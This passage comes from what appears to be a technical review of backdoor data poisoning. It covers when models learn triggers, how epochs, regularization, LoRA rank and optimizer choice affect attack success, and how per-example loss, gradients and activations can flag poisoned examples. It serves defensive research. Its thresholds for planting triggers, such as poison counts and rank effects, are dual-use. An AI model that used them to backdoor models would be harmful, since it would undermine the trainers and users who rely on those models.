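Later work casts doubt on the claim that models learn the main task first. In *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned BERT, a model similar to RoBERTa, on film reviews, some of them poisoned with inserted words or an inserted sentence. The gap between the model's outputs and the training labels shrank much faster on the poisoned reviews than on the clean ones.

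Wu and colleagues' explanation is that neural networks first learn rules whose output changes little from one input to the next. A backdoor is a rule of this kind, because every input with the trigger gets the same label. Judging a review is harder, since a small change in wording can reverse the answer. They add that limiting a model's capacity requires careful tuning for each attack and still works poorly against grammatical triggers.

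Zhu and colleagues saw the opposite order in RoBERTa, where accuracy rose before the ASR did. The two experiments used different models and different measures, so they don't show which of these caused the difference. Pretraining probably matters as well. Zhu and colleagues noted that the earlier work showing that poisoned images can be learned faster than clean ones used classifiers that had not been pretrained. When they trained a pretrained image classifier at a low learning rate, it learned the task before it learned a patch trigger. A trigger blended into the whole image still worked at every setting they tried.

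The order may also differ between parts of one model. In *Setting the Trap*, Tang, Yuan and colleagues (2023) froze RoBERTa and trained a small classifier on the output of each layer. Classifiers on the lowest layers quickly learned to recognise poisoned reviews, whether the trigger was an inserted word or a biblical style, but did much worse on clean reviews. The higher layers contained more of the meaning needed for the main task. Tang and colleagues used this difference in place of early stopping. They let a small classifier on a low layer learn the trigger, and had the main model ignore examples that were unusually easy for this classifier.

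*A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) still lists *moderate fitting* as effective against inserted words and grammatical triggers, repeating the original finding without its exceptions.

The newest test of gentler training is by Luo and colleagues. They first replaced feedback on the student's 16 likeliest tokens with feedback on the single token it had chosen. Then they also capped the size of the feedback, so that no token could cause a very large change. They call the capped version Lazy Defense. It needs no knowledge of the trigger or of which prompts contain it. The table gives the ASR for each version:

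| Teacher and student | Poisoned prompts | Epoch | 16 tokens | One token | One token, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights each | 30 | 8 | 66.1% | 35.7% | 14.0% |
| 3 billion weights each | 30 | 12 | 73.2% | 67.2% | 47.7% |
| 3 billion weights each | 50 | 12 | 67.0% | 70.3% | 69.5% |
| 3 billion and 1.5 billion | 50 | 12 | 91.3% | 18.6% | 1.0% |
| 3 billion and 1.5 billion | 50 | 16 | 96.1% | 80.4% | 20.2% |

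Gentler feedback delayed the backdoor but did not prevent it. In the smaller student, the attack success rate reached about 20% at epoch 8 with 16 tokens, at epoch 12 with one token and at epoch 16 with the cap, so each change delayed the backdoor by about four epochs. With 50 prompts and 3 billion weights in both models, the advantage had disappeared by epoch 12. In all three versions, the students still learned to refuse harmful requests that lacked the trigger. Luo and colleagues conclude that reliable protection remains an open problem.

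### When the window closes

Whether a trainer can stop in time depends on how long the model takes to learn the task and how long it takes to learn the trigger. If the trigger needs X exposures and there are *k* poisoned examples, the model learns it after roughly X / *k* epochs. If the task takes E epochs, there is a window only when

*k* < X / E

In Wan and colleagues' run with 100 poisoned examples, the poison's effect changed most between epochs 3 and 6, or 300 to 600 exposures. After two epochs the model was still 4.5% short of its final accuracy, so there was at best a narrow window in which stopping early would have limited the poisoning without losing much accuracy. If 300 poisoned examples needed the same number of exposures, the change would come between epochs 1 and 2, and there would be no such window.

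The formula is only approximate because it counts a repeated example the same as a new one. In Luo and colleagues' runs where both models had 3 billion weights, ten prompts took 12 epochs to reach an ASR of 44.7%, and thirty prompts passed that level between epochs 4 and 8. Cutting the prompts to a third therefore multiplied the epochs needed by between 1.5 and 3, whereas the formula predicts exactly 3.

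These runs also contain the clearest example of a window in which stopping early would protect the student. The student had learned to refuse by epoch 4, and with 10 poisoned prompts the trigger still had no effect at epoch 8. With 50, the attack success rate was already 16.0% at epoch 4 and 73.7% at epoch 8. The trainer would see almost the same refusal rates in both cases and would have no way of telling which run was safe to continue.

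The window for stopping early is most likely to exist when a pretrained model learns a simple task from data with very few poisoned examples and a small, local trigger. More poisoned examples, a trigger that changes the whole input, or training from scratch can remove it. Training that lasts only one epoch, as most pretraining does, may also have no such window. GPT-3.5-turbo learned the German switch in a single epoch, so training for fewer epochs was not an option.

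A trainer with unvetted data should still avoid epochs that don't improve the model, since they only add exposures to any poisoned examples. It makes sense to check performance on rare tasks as well as the average before deciding that the model has stopped improving. Stopping earlier than this definitely lowers quality, and the protection it gives depends on how many poisoned examples there are, which the trainer doesn't know. Checking the data is usually a better use of the trainer's effort.

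Anyone who tests a suspect source with a pilot run should train for at least as many epochs as in the real run and measure the ASR at several points. The same applies to published experiments. Measuring only at epoch 8 would have missed Luo and colleagues' backdoor, and measuring only at epoch 10 would have understated the one in CodeT5+. However, checkpoints from a long run are not a perfect substitute for short runs. If the learning rate falls over ten epochs, it is still high after the second, whereas a two-epoch run would have lowered it by then.

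## Optimizer, regularization and adapter size

The learning rate and the number of epochs limit how far training moves a model's weights. Regularization, adapter size and the optimizer affect which changes are easy to learn. A setting that made the main task easy to learn and the trigger hard to learn would protect a trainer who knew nothing about the trigger. Zhu and colleagues came close to this with a narrow bottleneck when the triggers were inserted words.

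### The slope of a backdoor learning curve

Regularization discourages complicated fits, most often by adding a penalty that grows with the size of the weights. In *Backdoor Learning Curves*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) studied how this penalty affects backdoors in image classifiers. Their classifiers minimise

clean loss + β × poisoned loss + λ × size of the weights

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and β sets how much the poisoned examples count, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). The backdoor learning curve shows the loss on test inputs with the trigger, measured against the target output, as β rises from 0 to 1. If the curve falls steeply, the model learns the backdoor even when the poisoned examples count for little.

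The slope at β = 0 turns this into a single number:

slope = −*G*(test) × *H*⁻¹ × *G*(poison)

*G*(test) is the gradient of the loss on the triggered test inputs, and *G*(poison) is the gradient of the loss on the poisoned training examples. *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, including the penalty, and measures how strongly that loss resists a change in the weights. Cinà and colleagues rescale the slope to lie between −1 and 1:

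θ = −(2/π) × arctan(slope)

A θ near 1 means fast learning of the backdoor, and a θ near 0 means almost none.

An influence function estimates how the loss on one test example would change if one training example counted slightly more. The slope is the sum of these estimates over every pair of a poisoned training example and a triggered test input. A trainer can therefore compare many settings without retraining on poisoned data for each. The calculation still requires poisoned examples, so a trainer who doesn't know the real trigger has to use a made-up one.

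In the toy model of the German backdoor, clean examples don't affect the trigger weight *v*, so only the penalty limits it. With a penalty of ½ × λ × *v*² and *k* poisoned examples, the slope due to this weight is about −*k*/λ. With ten poisoned examples, θ is 0.94 at λ = 1, 0.50 at λ = 10 and 0.06 at λ = 100. The same penalty limits the main task much less, because thousands of clean examples counteract it.

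Cinà and colleagues trained simple classifiers to separate two kinds of image, such as aeroplanes and frogs, with a trigger on 10% of the training images. Stronger penalties flattened the curve. At some settings, accuracy on clean images was high and the trigger mostly failed. The paper describes the loss of clean accuracy only as small. There were fewer such settings when the trigger was larger or more visible. One sentence in the paper places these settings at weak regularization for linear classifiers, but this conflicts with the other results and is probably a mistake. Among the seven training images that most influenced a test prediction, many contained the trigger when the penalty was weak, but not when it was strong.

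The slope is less useful for neural networks. The exact formula is unstable there, so Cinà and colleagues estimated the slope from the change in loss between β = 0 and a small value such as 0.01. They fine-tuned two networks, ResNet18 and the larger ResNet50, on ten classes of photographs:

| Network | Poison fraction | Epochs | θ | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 5% | 10 | 0.9955 | 41.6% | 95.9% |
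| ResNet50 | 5% | 10 | 0.9965 | 72.0% | 97.8% |
| ResNet18 | 15% | 10 | 0.9955 | 88.0% | 95.7% |
| ResNet50 | 15% | 50 | 0.9992 | 95.1% | 98.9% |

ResNet18 has the same θ at both poison fractions, although its ASR more than doubles. The rescaling also makes large differences in slope look small: a θ of 0.9955 corresponds to a slope of about −140, and a θ of 0.9992 to about −800. At a poison fraction of 5%, choosing the smaller network lowered the ASR by 30 points and clean accuracy by two. That is a fairly good trade, but the attack still succeeded 41.6% of the time.

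*Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) found that regularization usually lowered the ASR, though some forms had no effect or raised it slightly.

### Weight decay in fine-tuning

Trainers of language models mostly regularize through weight decay. Clarke and colleagues note that the penalty in their ridge regression is equivalent to weight decay, so we can use their formula to estimate the effect of stronger weight decay. A penalty ten times as strong multiplies both *a* and *c* by ten. With 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 perfectly matching clean examples, the fraction of the trait that the model attributes to the trigger would then fall from 0.76 to 0.24. An attacker could offset most of this drop by using ten times as many poisoned examples (50,000), which would bring the fraction back to 0.69.

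Weight decay has very little effect in short fine-tuning runs. In Lelle's runs, it shrank a weight by only about 0.02% in total, and weight decay a hundred times stronger would have shrunk it by only about 2%. Pretraining takes many more steps, so weight decay has more effect there.

With LoRA, weight decay pulls the adapter towards zero and therefore the model towards its original state, as in the ridge regression. In full fine-tuning, it pulls all the weights towards zero, which can erase some of what the model learned in pretraining. Strong weight decay could therefore damage a fully fine-tuned model without removing the trigger.

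### What the rank and the starting weights change

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, write a weight matrix W₀ with a LoRA adapter added as

W = W₀ + (α / *r*) × B × A

where B and A are the two small matrices that LoRA trains, *r* is the rank and α is a constant that the trainer chooses. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 8 for this matrix has 65,536, and one of rank 1 has 8,192. The rank also limits how many independent directions the change to W can have.

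*Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) identifies mathematically two settings that are decisive for robustness, the adapter's rank and the variance of its random starting weights. According to the analysis, a low rank makes a model more resistant to backdoors but less resistant to untargeted poisoning. Tests on BERT-large at ranks from 4 to 512 were consistent with this. Performance under untargeted poisoning fell sharply once the rank was below a threshold, while resistance to backdoors fell as the rank rose. Performance on clean data was stable at every rank, so clean results alone would not reveal these differences.

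A simpler calculation shows how both settings enter. Trainers usually start B at zero and A at random values with some variance σ². If *G* is the gradient for the full matrix W, the first step of SGD changes W by

−η × (α / *r*)² × *G* × Aᵀ × A

The product Aᵀ × A keeps only the part of the gradient that lies in *r* random directions. On average it equals *r* × σ² times the identity matrix, so the average change is −(η × α² × σ² / *r*) × *G*. A larger starting variance therefore acts like a higher learning rate early in training. Changing the rank changes the number of directions, and it also changes the size of the step unless the trainer adjusts α or the learning rate to compensate. With AdamW, whose updates depend little on the size of the gradient, the first step depends on α and σ but much less on the rank.

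The calculation doesn't explain why rank affects backdoors and untargeted poison differently. One possibility is that a backdoor needs its own direction, which a small adapter has little room for, while untargeted poison disturbs the few directions the task uses.

### Ranks from 1 to 64

Lelle repeated the LoRA backdoor in Qwen 2.5 1.5B at three ranks, always with 25 poisoned examples. The results were:

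| Rank | Runs | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 52.8% | 96.3% |
| 16 | 1 | 100% | 95.7% |
| 32 | 3 | 100% | 95.4% |

This fits the theory, since the lower rank weakened the backdoor without harming the task. The figure for rank 16 comes from a single run, but 24 poisoned examples had given a mean of 94% over three runs at that rank. The multiplier α / *r* doesn't explain the result either. Lelle kept α at 16, so the multiplier was twice as large at rank 8 as at rank 16, yet the backdoor was weaker at rank 8.

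At rank 16, Lelle's ASR was 46% with 18 poisoned examples and 56% with 19, so halving the rank gave only a little protection, about as much as removing six of the 25 poisoned examples. An attacker could probably compensate by adding a few more, although Lelle did not test larger numbers at rank 8.

*Poison with Style* (2026) found the same trend in a model that writes code. The poison taught the model to write insecure code when the prompt had a certain style, and the ASR rose as the rank increased from 4 to 32. The paper's explanation is that a higher rank can capture more complex changes and comes closer to full fine-tuning.

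Clarke and colleagues found no such trend. They trained Gemma-3-4b-it on 15,000 poisoned and 15,000 clean number lists, using ranks of 1, 4, 8, 16 and 64. They set α to four times the rank, which kept the multiplier constant. The student learned to answer Michael in German at every rank. The highest rate of German answers in each run, averaged over three runs per rank, was between 83.3% and 94.0%.

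We think the amount of poison most likely explains the difference. Lelle's 25 examples were only just enough at rank 16, whereas Clarke and colleagues used several times the minimum for Gemma. With that much poison, even a weaker learner would succeed. In Lelle's results too, going from rank 16 to 32 made no difference once the ASR was 100%.

The behaviour may also have needed very little capacity. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues that a student picks up a hidden trait largely by learning one direction in its activations, the same direction that the trait's instruction adds in the teacher. A rank-1 adapter can produce such a change. Nief and colleagues similarly report that keeping only the strongest component of each adapter preserved most of the hidden trait at ranks below 64.

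A higher rank doesn't always strengthen a hidden trait. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on number lists from a teacher model with a preference for a particular animal, without planting a trigger. When that animal was the wolf, 9% of answers named it before training, compared with 1% after training at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. The preference was strongest at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles. It mostly disappeared when the system prompt in testing differed from the one in training, so the prompt acted somewhat like a trigger.

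Nief and colleagues saw no transfer with full fine-tuning and conclude that the effect is an artifact of LoRA. Clarke and colleagues' results count against this as a general rule. All nine of their full fine-tuning runs learned the German trigger, although six lost it completely between epochs 7 and 16. None of nine comparable LoRA runs lost it in 20 epochs. The learning rates also differed (2 × 10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning and 10⁻⁴ for LoRA), so the experiment doesn't show that training all the weights caused the six runs to lose the trigger.

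Together, the tests support the predicted effect of rank on backdoors when there is little poisoned data, but they don't show that a low rank protects a model regardless of how much there is.

### SGD and AdamW

AdamW makes two additions to plain SGD. It averages past gradients and rescales the step for each weight. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) points out that SGD with momentum has only the averaging and RMSProp has only the rescaling. Comparing all four optimizers can show which addition matters.

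Clarke and colleagues compared plain SGD with AdamW in the German experiment, using the same 15,000 poisoned and 15,000 clean lists. With AdamW and a rank of 8, the highest rates of German answers for Michael were between 88% and 98%. With SGD, the student never answered in German in nine runs, three each at learning rates of 10⁻⁴, 10⁻³ and 10⁻².

The result was different in the bird experiment, where Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 examples, 8% of them poisoned. With AdamW, the 19th-century persona appeared in 16.0% to 80.5% of answers to Michael and in at most 5.0% of other answers. With SGD, it appeared in 8.8% of answers to Michael and 10.1% of the others. They conclude that SGD passed on the persona without tying it to the name. Both SGD rates are low and the judge was lenient, so the evidence that SGD didn't tie the persona to the name is stronger than the evidence that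 it passed the persona on.

They also warn that the SGD runs may have had too little training, even where the training loss matched. A model trained on number lists can lower its loss mainly by learning what the lists generally look like, so its loss is weak evidence of whether it has learned a faint German signal.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* investigated the cause using a hidden love of cats as the trait, with no planted trigger. Plain SGD again reached a similarly low loss without passing on the trait. The researchers then ran Adam for one epoch, recorded how much it scaled each weight's step, and used those fixed scales in a new SGD run. The trait transferred, and it still did with a much cruder version that froze the 10% of weights with the smallest scales and gave all the others the same scale. The smallest scales belong to the weights with the largest gradients,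 so Adam seems to help the trait transfer mainly by stopping a few weights from dominating the update.

Even this finding is disputed. The same paper acknowledges that Nief and colleagues got SGD to pass on a hidden trait by tuning its settings, but reports failing to reproduce their result. It also states that it has no principled explanation for why separate scaling is necessary in its own runs.

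Models trained with SGD can learn ordinary image triggers. Cinà and colleagues trained their ResNets using SGD with momentum, and the ASR reached 95.1%. *BackWeak* (2025) fine-tuned image classifiers on poisoned data with both SGD (learning rate 10⁻⁴) and Adam (10⁻⁶), with the rates set to keep the steps similarly small. The backdoor worked with both, and the choice of optimizer made little difference. The German experiment therefore doesn't show that plain SGD prevents backdoors in general.

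The optimizer has had mixed effects on poisoning without a trigger. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) re-tested two targeted attacks that earlier work had tried only on image models pretrained with Adam. When the models used SGD and data augmentation (random changes to the training images), the success rates dropped to 51% and 19%. The test changed two settings at once, so it can't show how much of the drop came from SGD. In *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (2022), an untargeted poison cut the accuracy of a ten-class image classifier to an average of 12.2% across nine combinations of optimizer and learning-rate schedule. The spread across those combinations was 1.2 points, compared with 31.2 points for random noise.

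### Why adaptive steps might help a trigger

Adaptive steps could favour a trigger because it is rare. The original Adam paper, quoted in *Agents-K1* (2026), says that Adam "can take advantage of sparse features". In the toy model, with one poisoned example every 1,000 steps and a β₂ of 0.999, each exposure moves the trigger weight by about 25 η in total. A weight that gets a similar gradient at every step moves by about η each time. Under SGD, equal gradients would move both weights equally.

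Whether this matters for real triggers is conjecture. It can't explain the German experiment, where half of all the examples contained the name Michael.

Adaptive steps could also help because the trigger is a weak feature, which is a better fit for the German experiment. Suppose that every poisoned example has a task feature of strength *f* and a trigger feature of strength *s*, and that training starts from zero. Under SGD, each weight grows in proportion to its feature's strength, and its effect on the output is the weight times that strength again. The trigger's share of the learned association is therefore

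*s*² / (*s*² + *f*²)

If an optimizer instead moves both weights by the same amount, as Adam roughly does, the share is

*s* / (*s* + *f*)

In Clarke and colleagues' illustration, *c*/*a* is 30, so *f* is about 5.5 times *s*. The trigger's share is then 3% under SGD and 15% under equal steps. Under either optimizer, clean examples would then weaken the task's part of the association and leave more for the trigger to account for. The formula therefore describes an early advantage for the trigger under Adam, not a permanent difference between the optimizers.

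This is our conjecture. A direct test would be to make the trigger a longer, more prominent part of each prompt and compare the optimizers again. If SGD failed only with the short name, the weak feature would be a likely cause. If it also failed with the prominent trigger, undertraining or the faint German signal would be more plausible.

### Choosing these settings for unvetted data

A trainer can reasonably choose the lowest rank at which the model performs its intended task well, including on rare kinds of input. This might raise the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs, but in Lelle's experiment the increase was only about six. It might also make untargeted poison more harmful. A small adapter doesn't solve the problem of a backdoor already in the base model, since *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) found that LoRA fine-tuning is poor at removing existing backdoors.

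Replacing AdamW with SGD is a poor precaution against poisoning. *Do We Need Adam?* cites earlier work in which SGD was the only common optimizer to fall behind in language-model training, though the paper found SGD surprisingly strong in reinforcement learning. The language-model experiments in which SGD failed to teach a trigger used hidden signals in number lists, or a persona that had to spread from bird names to unrelated questions. Most attackers would include the target output in the poisoned examples, which makes it much easier to learn. Raising SGD's learning rate until the model learns the main task might also restore the trigger.

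Stronger regularization is more promising for small classifiers than for language models. Someone training a simple image classifier can plant a harmless test trigger, try several penalties, and keep the strongest penalty that doesn't noticeably lower accuracy. This test may overestimate the protection, because the real trigger may be larger or more distinctive.

When a trainer tests a suspect data source with a pilot run, the pilot should use the same optimizer, rank, α and weight decay as the real run, and full fine-tuning if the real run does. A pilot at rank 8 could show an ASR of around 50% for a backdoor that works every time at rank 16. With fewer poisoned examples, it might not reveal the backdoor at all.

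An experiment measuring the effect of rank should use poison counts near the threshold, such as 15, 25 and 50 in Lelle's setting, because a large amount of poison can hide any difference. It would also help to repeat the comparison with α fixed and with α / *r* fixed. The learning rate needs to be tuned separately on clean data for each rank and each optimizer.

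## What the training record can reveal

Training programs usually log the average loss, which is almost useless for finding a backdoor. If the loss on ten poisoned examples in a dataset of 10,000 falls from 5 to 0 as the model learns the trigger, that lowers the average by only 0.005. The final average doesn't show whether a backdoor formed either. Pallakonda and colleagues compared runs that differed only in their seed. The attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%, but the final training losses were within 0.007 of each other.

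The loss on each individual example is more informative. A trainer can record it without knowing the trigger, whereas the ASR and the backdoor learning slope both require inputs that contain a trigger. Trainers can use these losses to flag suspicious examples, and two rates describe how well this works:

precision = poisoned examples flagged / all examples flagged

recall = poisoned examples flagged / all poisoned examples

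Flagging examples at random gives a precision equal to the poison fraction. A precision of 26% is therefore a very good result if 1% of the data is poisoned, but a modest one if 10% is.

### Images that a classifier learns too easily

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* bases a defence on the fast drop in loss on poisoned images. In its tests, 10% of the CIFAR10 training images were poisoned. For six of the nine attacks, the average loss on these images was almost zero after two epochs, and for the other three it fell more slowly. The loss generally fell faster for attacks with a higher attack success rate. With a small patch as the trigger, it also fell faster at a poison fraction of 10% than at 5% or 1%.

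Deleting the images with the lowest loss after a few epochs misses some poisoned images, because some still have a high loss when the average is near zero. Those left behind may be enough, since some of these attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images. If the trainer waits longer, many clean images reach a low loss too. After 20 epochs of ordinary training with the patch trigger, only 26% of the 500 images with the lowest loss were poisoned.

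The defence therefore changes the training itself. A run of 100 epochs has four stages:

1. For 20 epochs, the training program minimises sign(ℓ − γ) × ℓ for each image, where ℓ is the loss and γ is 0.5. This is ordinary training while the loss is above 0.5. Below 0.5 the sign is negative, so the program pushes the loss back up.
2. The program then isolates the 1% of images with the lowest loss.
3. It trains normally on the whole dataset for 60 epochs to recover accuracy.
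4. For the last 20 epochs, at a low learning rate, it minimises the average loss on the other images minus the average loss on the isolated ones. This makes the model unlearn the link between the trigger and the target class.

According to the paper, the first stage works because the loss on clean images stays near the threshold, while the loss on poisoned images drops so fast that it falls below it. In the three datasets tested, every image isolated with the threshold was poisoned, compared with 26%, 89% and 21% of those isolated without it.

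Even at 100% precision, recall is only 10%, because the 500 isolated images are a tenth of the 5,000 poisoned ones. That is enough for the last stage, since all the poisoned images tie the same kind of trigger to the same class. Averaged over ten attacks on CIFAR10, the defence reduced the ASR from 97.7% to 7.7%. Clean accuracy was slightly higher with the defence (84.8% compared with 83.6%). On data without any poison, the defence lowered accuracy by 0.7 points.

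Deleting the isolated images and retraining from scratch left the patch trigger's attack success rate at 100%, because 4,500 poisoned images remained. Isolating and deleting 20% of the dataset before retraining lowered the rate to 11.2%, but at least half of the deleted images were clean.

The perfect precision comes from a single type of trigger at a poison fraction of 10%. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences on images, tested the isolation stage on an attack that leaves the labels correct. At a poison fraction of 10%, all 500 isolated images were poisoned. At 5%, none were, although a random selection would have included about 25.

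Class sizes in CIFAR10 may explain the difference. An attack that leaves labels correct can poison only images from the target class, and each class makes up 10% of the dataset. Poisoning 10% of the dataset therefore puts the trigger on every image in the target class, and the network can identify the class by the trigger alone. At 5%, half of the class has no trigger, so the network also has to learn what the objects look like.

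This can't be the whole explanation. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* reports that its defence lowered the ASR of what appears to be the same attack from 54.4% to zero at a poison fraction of only 1%. The two studies used different networks, so a method that isolates poison well in one network may fail in another.

### Comparing whole loss paths

In *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) found that classifiers learned some kinds of poisoned images faster than clean images and others more slowly. When the trigger was faint random noise over the whole image, the poisoned images were harder to learn than clean ones at a low poison fraction and easier at a high one.

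Their method, BaDLoss, therefore flags any image with an unusual loss path. It requires 250 training images that the trainer knows are clean, which they call probes. The training program trains a model for 30 epochs and computes the loss on every image after each epoch, which gives each image a list of 30 losses. The distance between an image with losses ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on and a probe with losses *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on is

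distance = √((ℓ₁ − *q*₁)² + (ℓ₂ − *q*₂)² + …)

An image's anomaly score is based on its average distance to the 50 nearest probes. Because only the nearest probes count, a difficult clean image can still get a low score if some of the probes are difficult too. The trainer deletes the 40% of images with the highest scores and trains a new model on the rest.

These invented paths over three epochs show why the method can work in both directions:

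| Image | Loss after epochs 1, 2 and 3 | Distance to the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 2.0, 1.2, 0.7 | 0 |
| Clean | 2.1, 1.1, 0.8 | 0.17 |
| Poisoned, learned quickly | 2.0, 0.2, 0.0 | 1.22 |
| Poisoned, learned slowly | 2.3, 2.2, 1.9 | 1.59 |

A filter for low loss would catch only the third image, and a filter for high loss only the fourth.

Alex and colleagues tested BaDLoss on datasets that contained several attacks at once. About 8% of the images were poisoned in CIFAR10 and about 10% in GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs:

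| Defence | ASR, CIFAR10 | Clean accuracy, CIFAR10 | ASR, traffic signs | Clean accuracy, traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 91.8% | 89.2% | 97.1% |
| Deleting the 15% with the lowest loss | 63.9% | 90.7% | 86.2% | 97.1% |
| BaDLoss | 8.0% | 88.4% | 10.3% | 94.8% |

The second row is for a modified version of *Anti-Backdoor Learning*. Alex and colleagues found the original's unlearning stage unstable, so they replaced it with deletion and retraining. The result is therefore a fair test of low loss as a signal of poisoning, but not of the original defence.

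These results measure the ASR after retraining, so they don't show how much of the poison BaDLoss found. But if 8% of the images are poisoned and the trainer deletes 40%, at most a fifth of the deleted images can be poisoned. In CIFAR10, that means deleting at least 16,000 clean images. Average accuracy fell by only 3.3 points, but Alex and colleagues warn that it may fall more on rare classes, whose loss paths are less stable and look more suspicious.

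BaDLoss was also less reliable against some triggers. In the traffic-sign data, one of the simultaneous attacks still had an ASR of 49.3%. When each attack was used alone on that data, BaDLoss reduced the average ASR only from 74.4% to 32.7%. One possible reason is that some poisoned images have normal-looking loss paths. If images with the noise trigger are harder than clean ones at low poison fractions and easier at high ones, their loss paths should look normal somewhere in between.

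### Why some filters look for high loss and others for low loss

Wan and colleagues flagged examples with high loss, the opposite of what *Anti-Backdoor Learning* does. They used the setup of their early-stopping test, with 100 poisoned examples among about 5,000. They computed the loss on every training example with models at different stages of training, and counted how much data they would have to remove, starting from the highest loss, to catch half of the poisoned examples:

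| Model used to compute the loss | Data removed to catch half of the poison | Compared with random removal |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 22.4% | 2.2 times as efficient |
| After two epochs | 6.3% | 7.9 times as efficient |
| After six epochs | 53.2% | slightly worse |

Removing 6.3% of the data and retraining cut the rate at which the model misread negative texts as positive from 92.8% to 35.2%. It also lowered ordinary accuracy by 3.0%.

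The two approaches don't contradict each other, because the loss on a poisoned example can start high and end low. The following losses are invented, but they match the pattern in Wan and colleagues' results:

| Example | Before training | Epoch 2 | Epoch 6 | Epoch 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy clean example | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Difficult clean example | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| Poisoned example | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.02 |

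Before fine-tuning, the poisoned example has about the same loss as a difficult clean one. By epoch 2, the model is better at judging sentiment, so it gives the poisoned label an even lower probability. It then learns that the trigger predicts this label, and the loss drops sharply. Removing high-loss examples therefore works at epoch 2, while removing low-loss examples works at epoch 10. Around epoch 6, neither helps much. Wan and colleagues' median poisoned example was near the middle of the loss ranking at that point, so either filter would have had to remove about half the data to catch half of the poison.

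Two differences explain why *Anti-Backdoor Learning* observed hardly any of the high-loss stage. Its networks started from random weights, so every image had about the same loss at first (around ln 10, or 2.3, with ten classes). Wan and colleagues' model had already learned enough about language for a false label to produce an unusually high loss. The image classifiers also trained on far more poison, with 10,000 exposures to poisoned examples after two epochs, compared with 200 for Wan and colleagues' model.

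Early stopping relies on the same high-loss stage, when the model has learned the task but not yet the trigger. A trainer who saves only the final model can miss this stage. It is safer to record each example's loss before training and at several points during it, and to inspect the examples with the highest and lowest losses each time. BaDLoss compares each example's loss throughout training, so the trainer doesn't have to pick the right moment, but Alex and colleagues tested this only on images.

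### When data augmentation slows the trigger down

In most cases that Wu and colleagues examined in BackdoorBench, the loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones, and the gap was wider with more poison or a stronger trigger. With small patches, however, the loss sometimes fell more slowly on poisoned images than on clean ones, even though the backdoor eventually had a high attack success rate.

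They attribute this to data augmentation. A random crop, for instance, can cut off a patch in the corner, so the patch appears less consistently during training. They don't test this by training without augmentation, but it would explain the conflict with *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, where the loss on patched images fell very quickly. That study used no augmentation while comparing and isolating images, and Alex and colleagues used none while recording loss paths.

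Both methods therefore need a special training run without augmentation. The losses from an ordinary run could show a different pattern. Computing them on unaltered images at each checkpoint would remove some of the noise, but the model would still have learned from augmented images.

### Gradient size and direction

An example's gradient shows how strongly it pulls on the weights, and its size is closely related to the loss. In the toy model of the German backdoor, a poisoned example has a loss of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability of German, and its gradient on the trigger weight has size 1 − *p*:

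| Probability of German | Loss | Gradient size |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.6 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A poisoned example's loss and gradient size are both large while the model predicts it poorly and fall to near zero once the model has learned the trigger, so both depend on when they are measured. In a real network, gradient size also depends on the input and the rest of the weights, so it can add some information beyond the loss.

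Wu and colleagues measured average gradient sizes for an attack that faintly blends a second image into the whole picture as the trigger. Poisoned images had much larger gradients than clean ones at every poison fraction and trigger strength they tested, especially in early epochs. They suggest this is because the poisoned images come from many classes and look very different, yet the model must learn to give them all the same label. When only 0.1% of the images were poisoned, their combined effect on training was still weak despite the large gradients.

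They also measured how well the gradients agreed. For one weight and one group of examples, the gradient signal-to-noise ratio is

ratio = (average gradient)² / variance of the gradients

Suppose four poisoned examples have gradients of −0.8, −1.0, −1.0 and −1.2 on some weight. Their average is −1.0 and their variance is 0.02, so the ratio of the squared average to the variance is 50. Four clean examples with gradients of 1.0, −1.0, 0.6 and −0.2 have an average of 0.1 and a variance of 0.59, so their ratio is about 0.02. In Wu and colleagues' runs, the ratio was much larger for poisoned images than for clean ones, again mostly early in training.

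This ratio is more useful to an experimenter than to a trainer, because it requires knowing which examples are poisoned. A trainer could instead compute it for each data source and look for one whose examples agree unusually well. A harmless source on a narrow subject would probably stand out too, so it is fairest to compare each source with others of the same kind.

Ordinary training logs don't contain these measurements, because the training program computes only an average gradient for each batch. Separate gradients for each example require extra computation and, for a large model, a lot of memory. They are more practical with LoRA, because they cover only the small adapter.

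Another measure, which takes less computation, is how often the model forgets an image. An image counts as forgotten if the model classifies it correctly after one epoch and incorrectly after the next. Wu and colleagues found that, with the blended trigger, the model forgot poisoned images less often as the poison fraction and trigger strength increased. It forgot them less often than clean images only when both were high enough. The amount of poison can therefore reverse the difference between poisoned and clean images, as it can with loss paths.

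### Outliers in internal representations

The spectral signature method looks for poisoned examples among a model's activations. The trainer runs every training example through the trained model and saves its activations from a late layer as a list of numbers, *h*. The next step is to find the direction *u* along which these lists vary the most (the top eigenvector of their covariance matrix). With μ for the average list, each example gets the score

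score = (*u* · (*h* − μ))²

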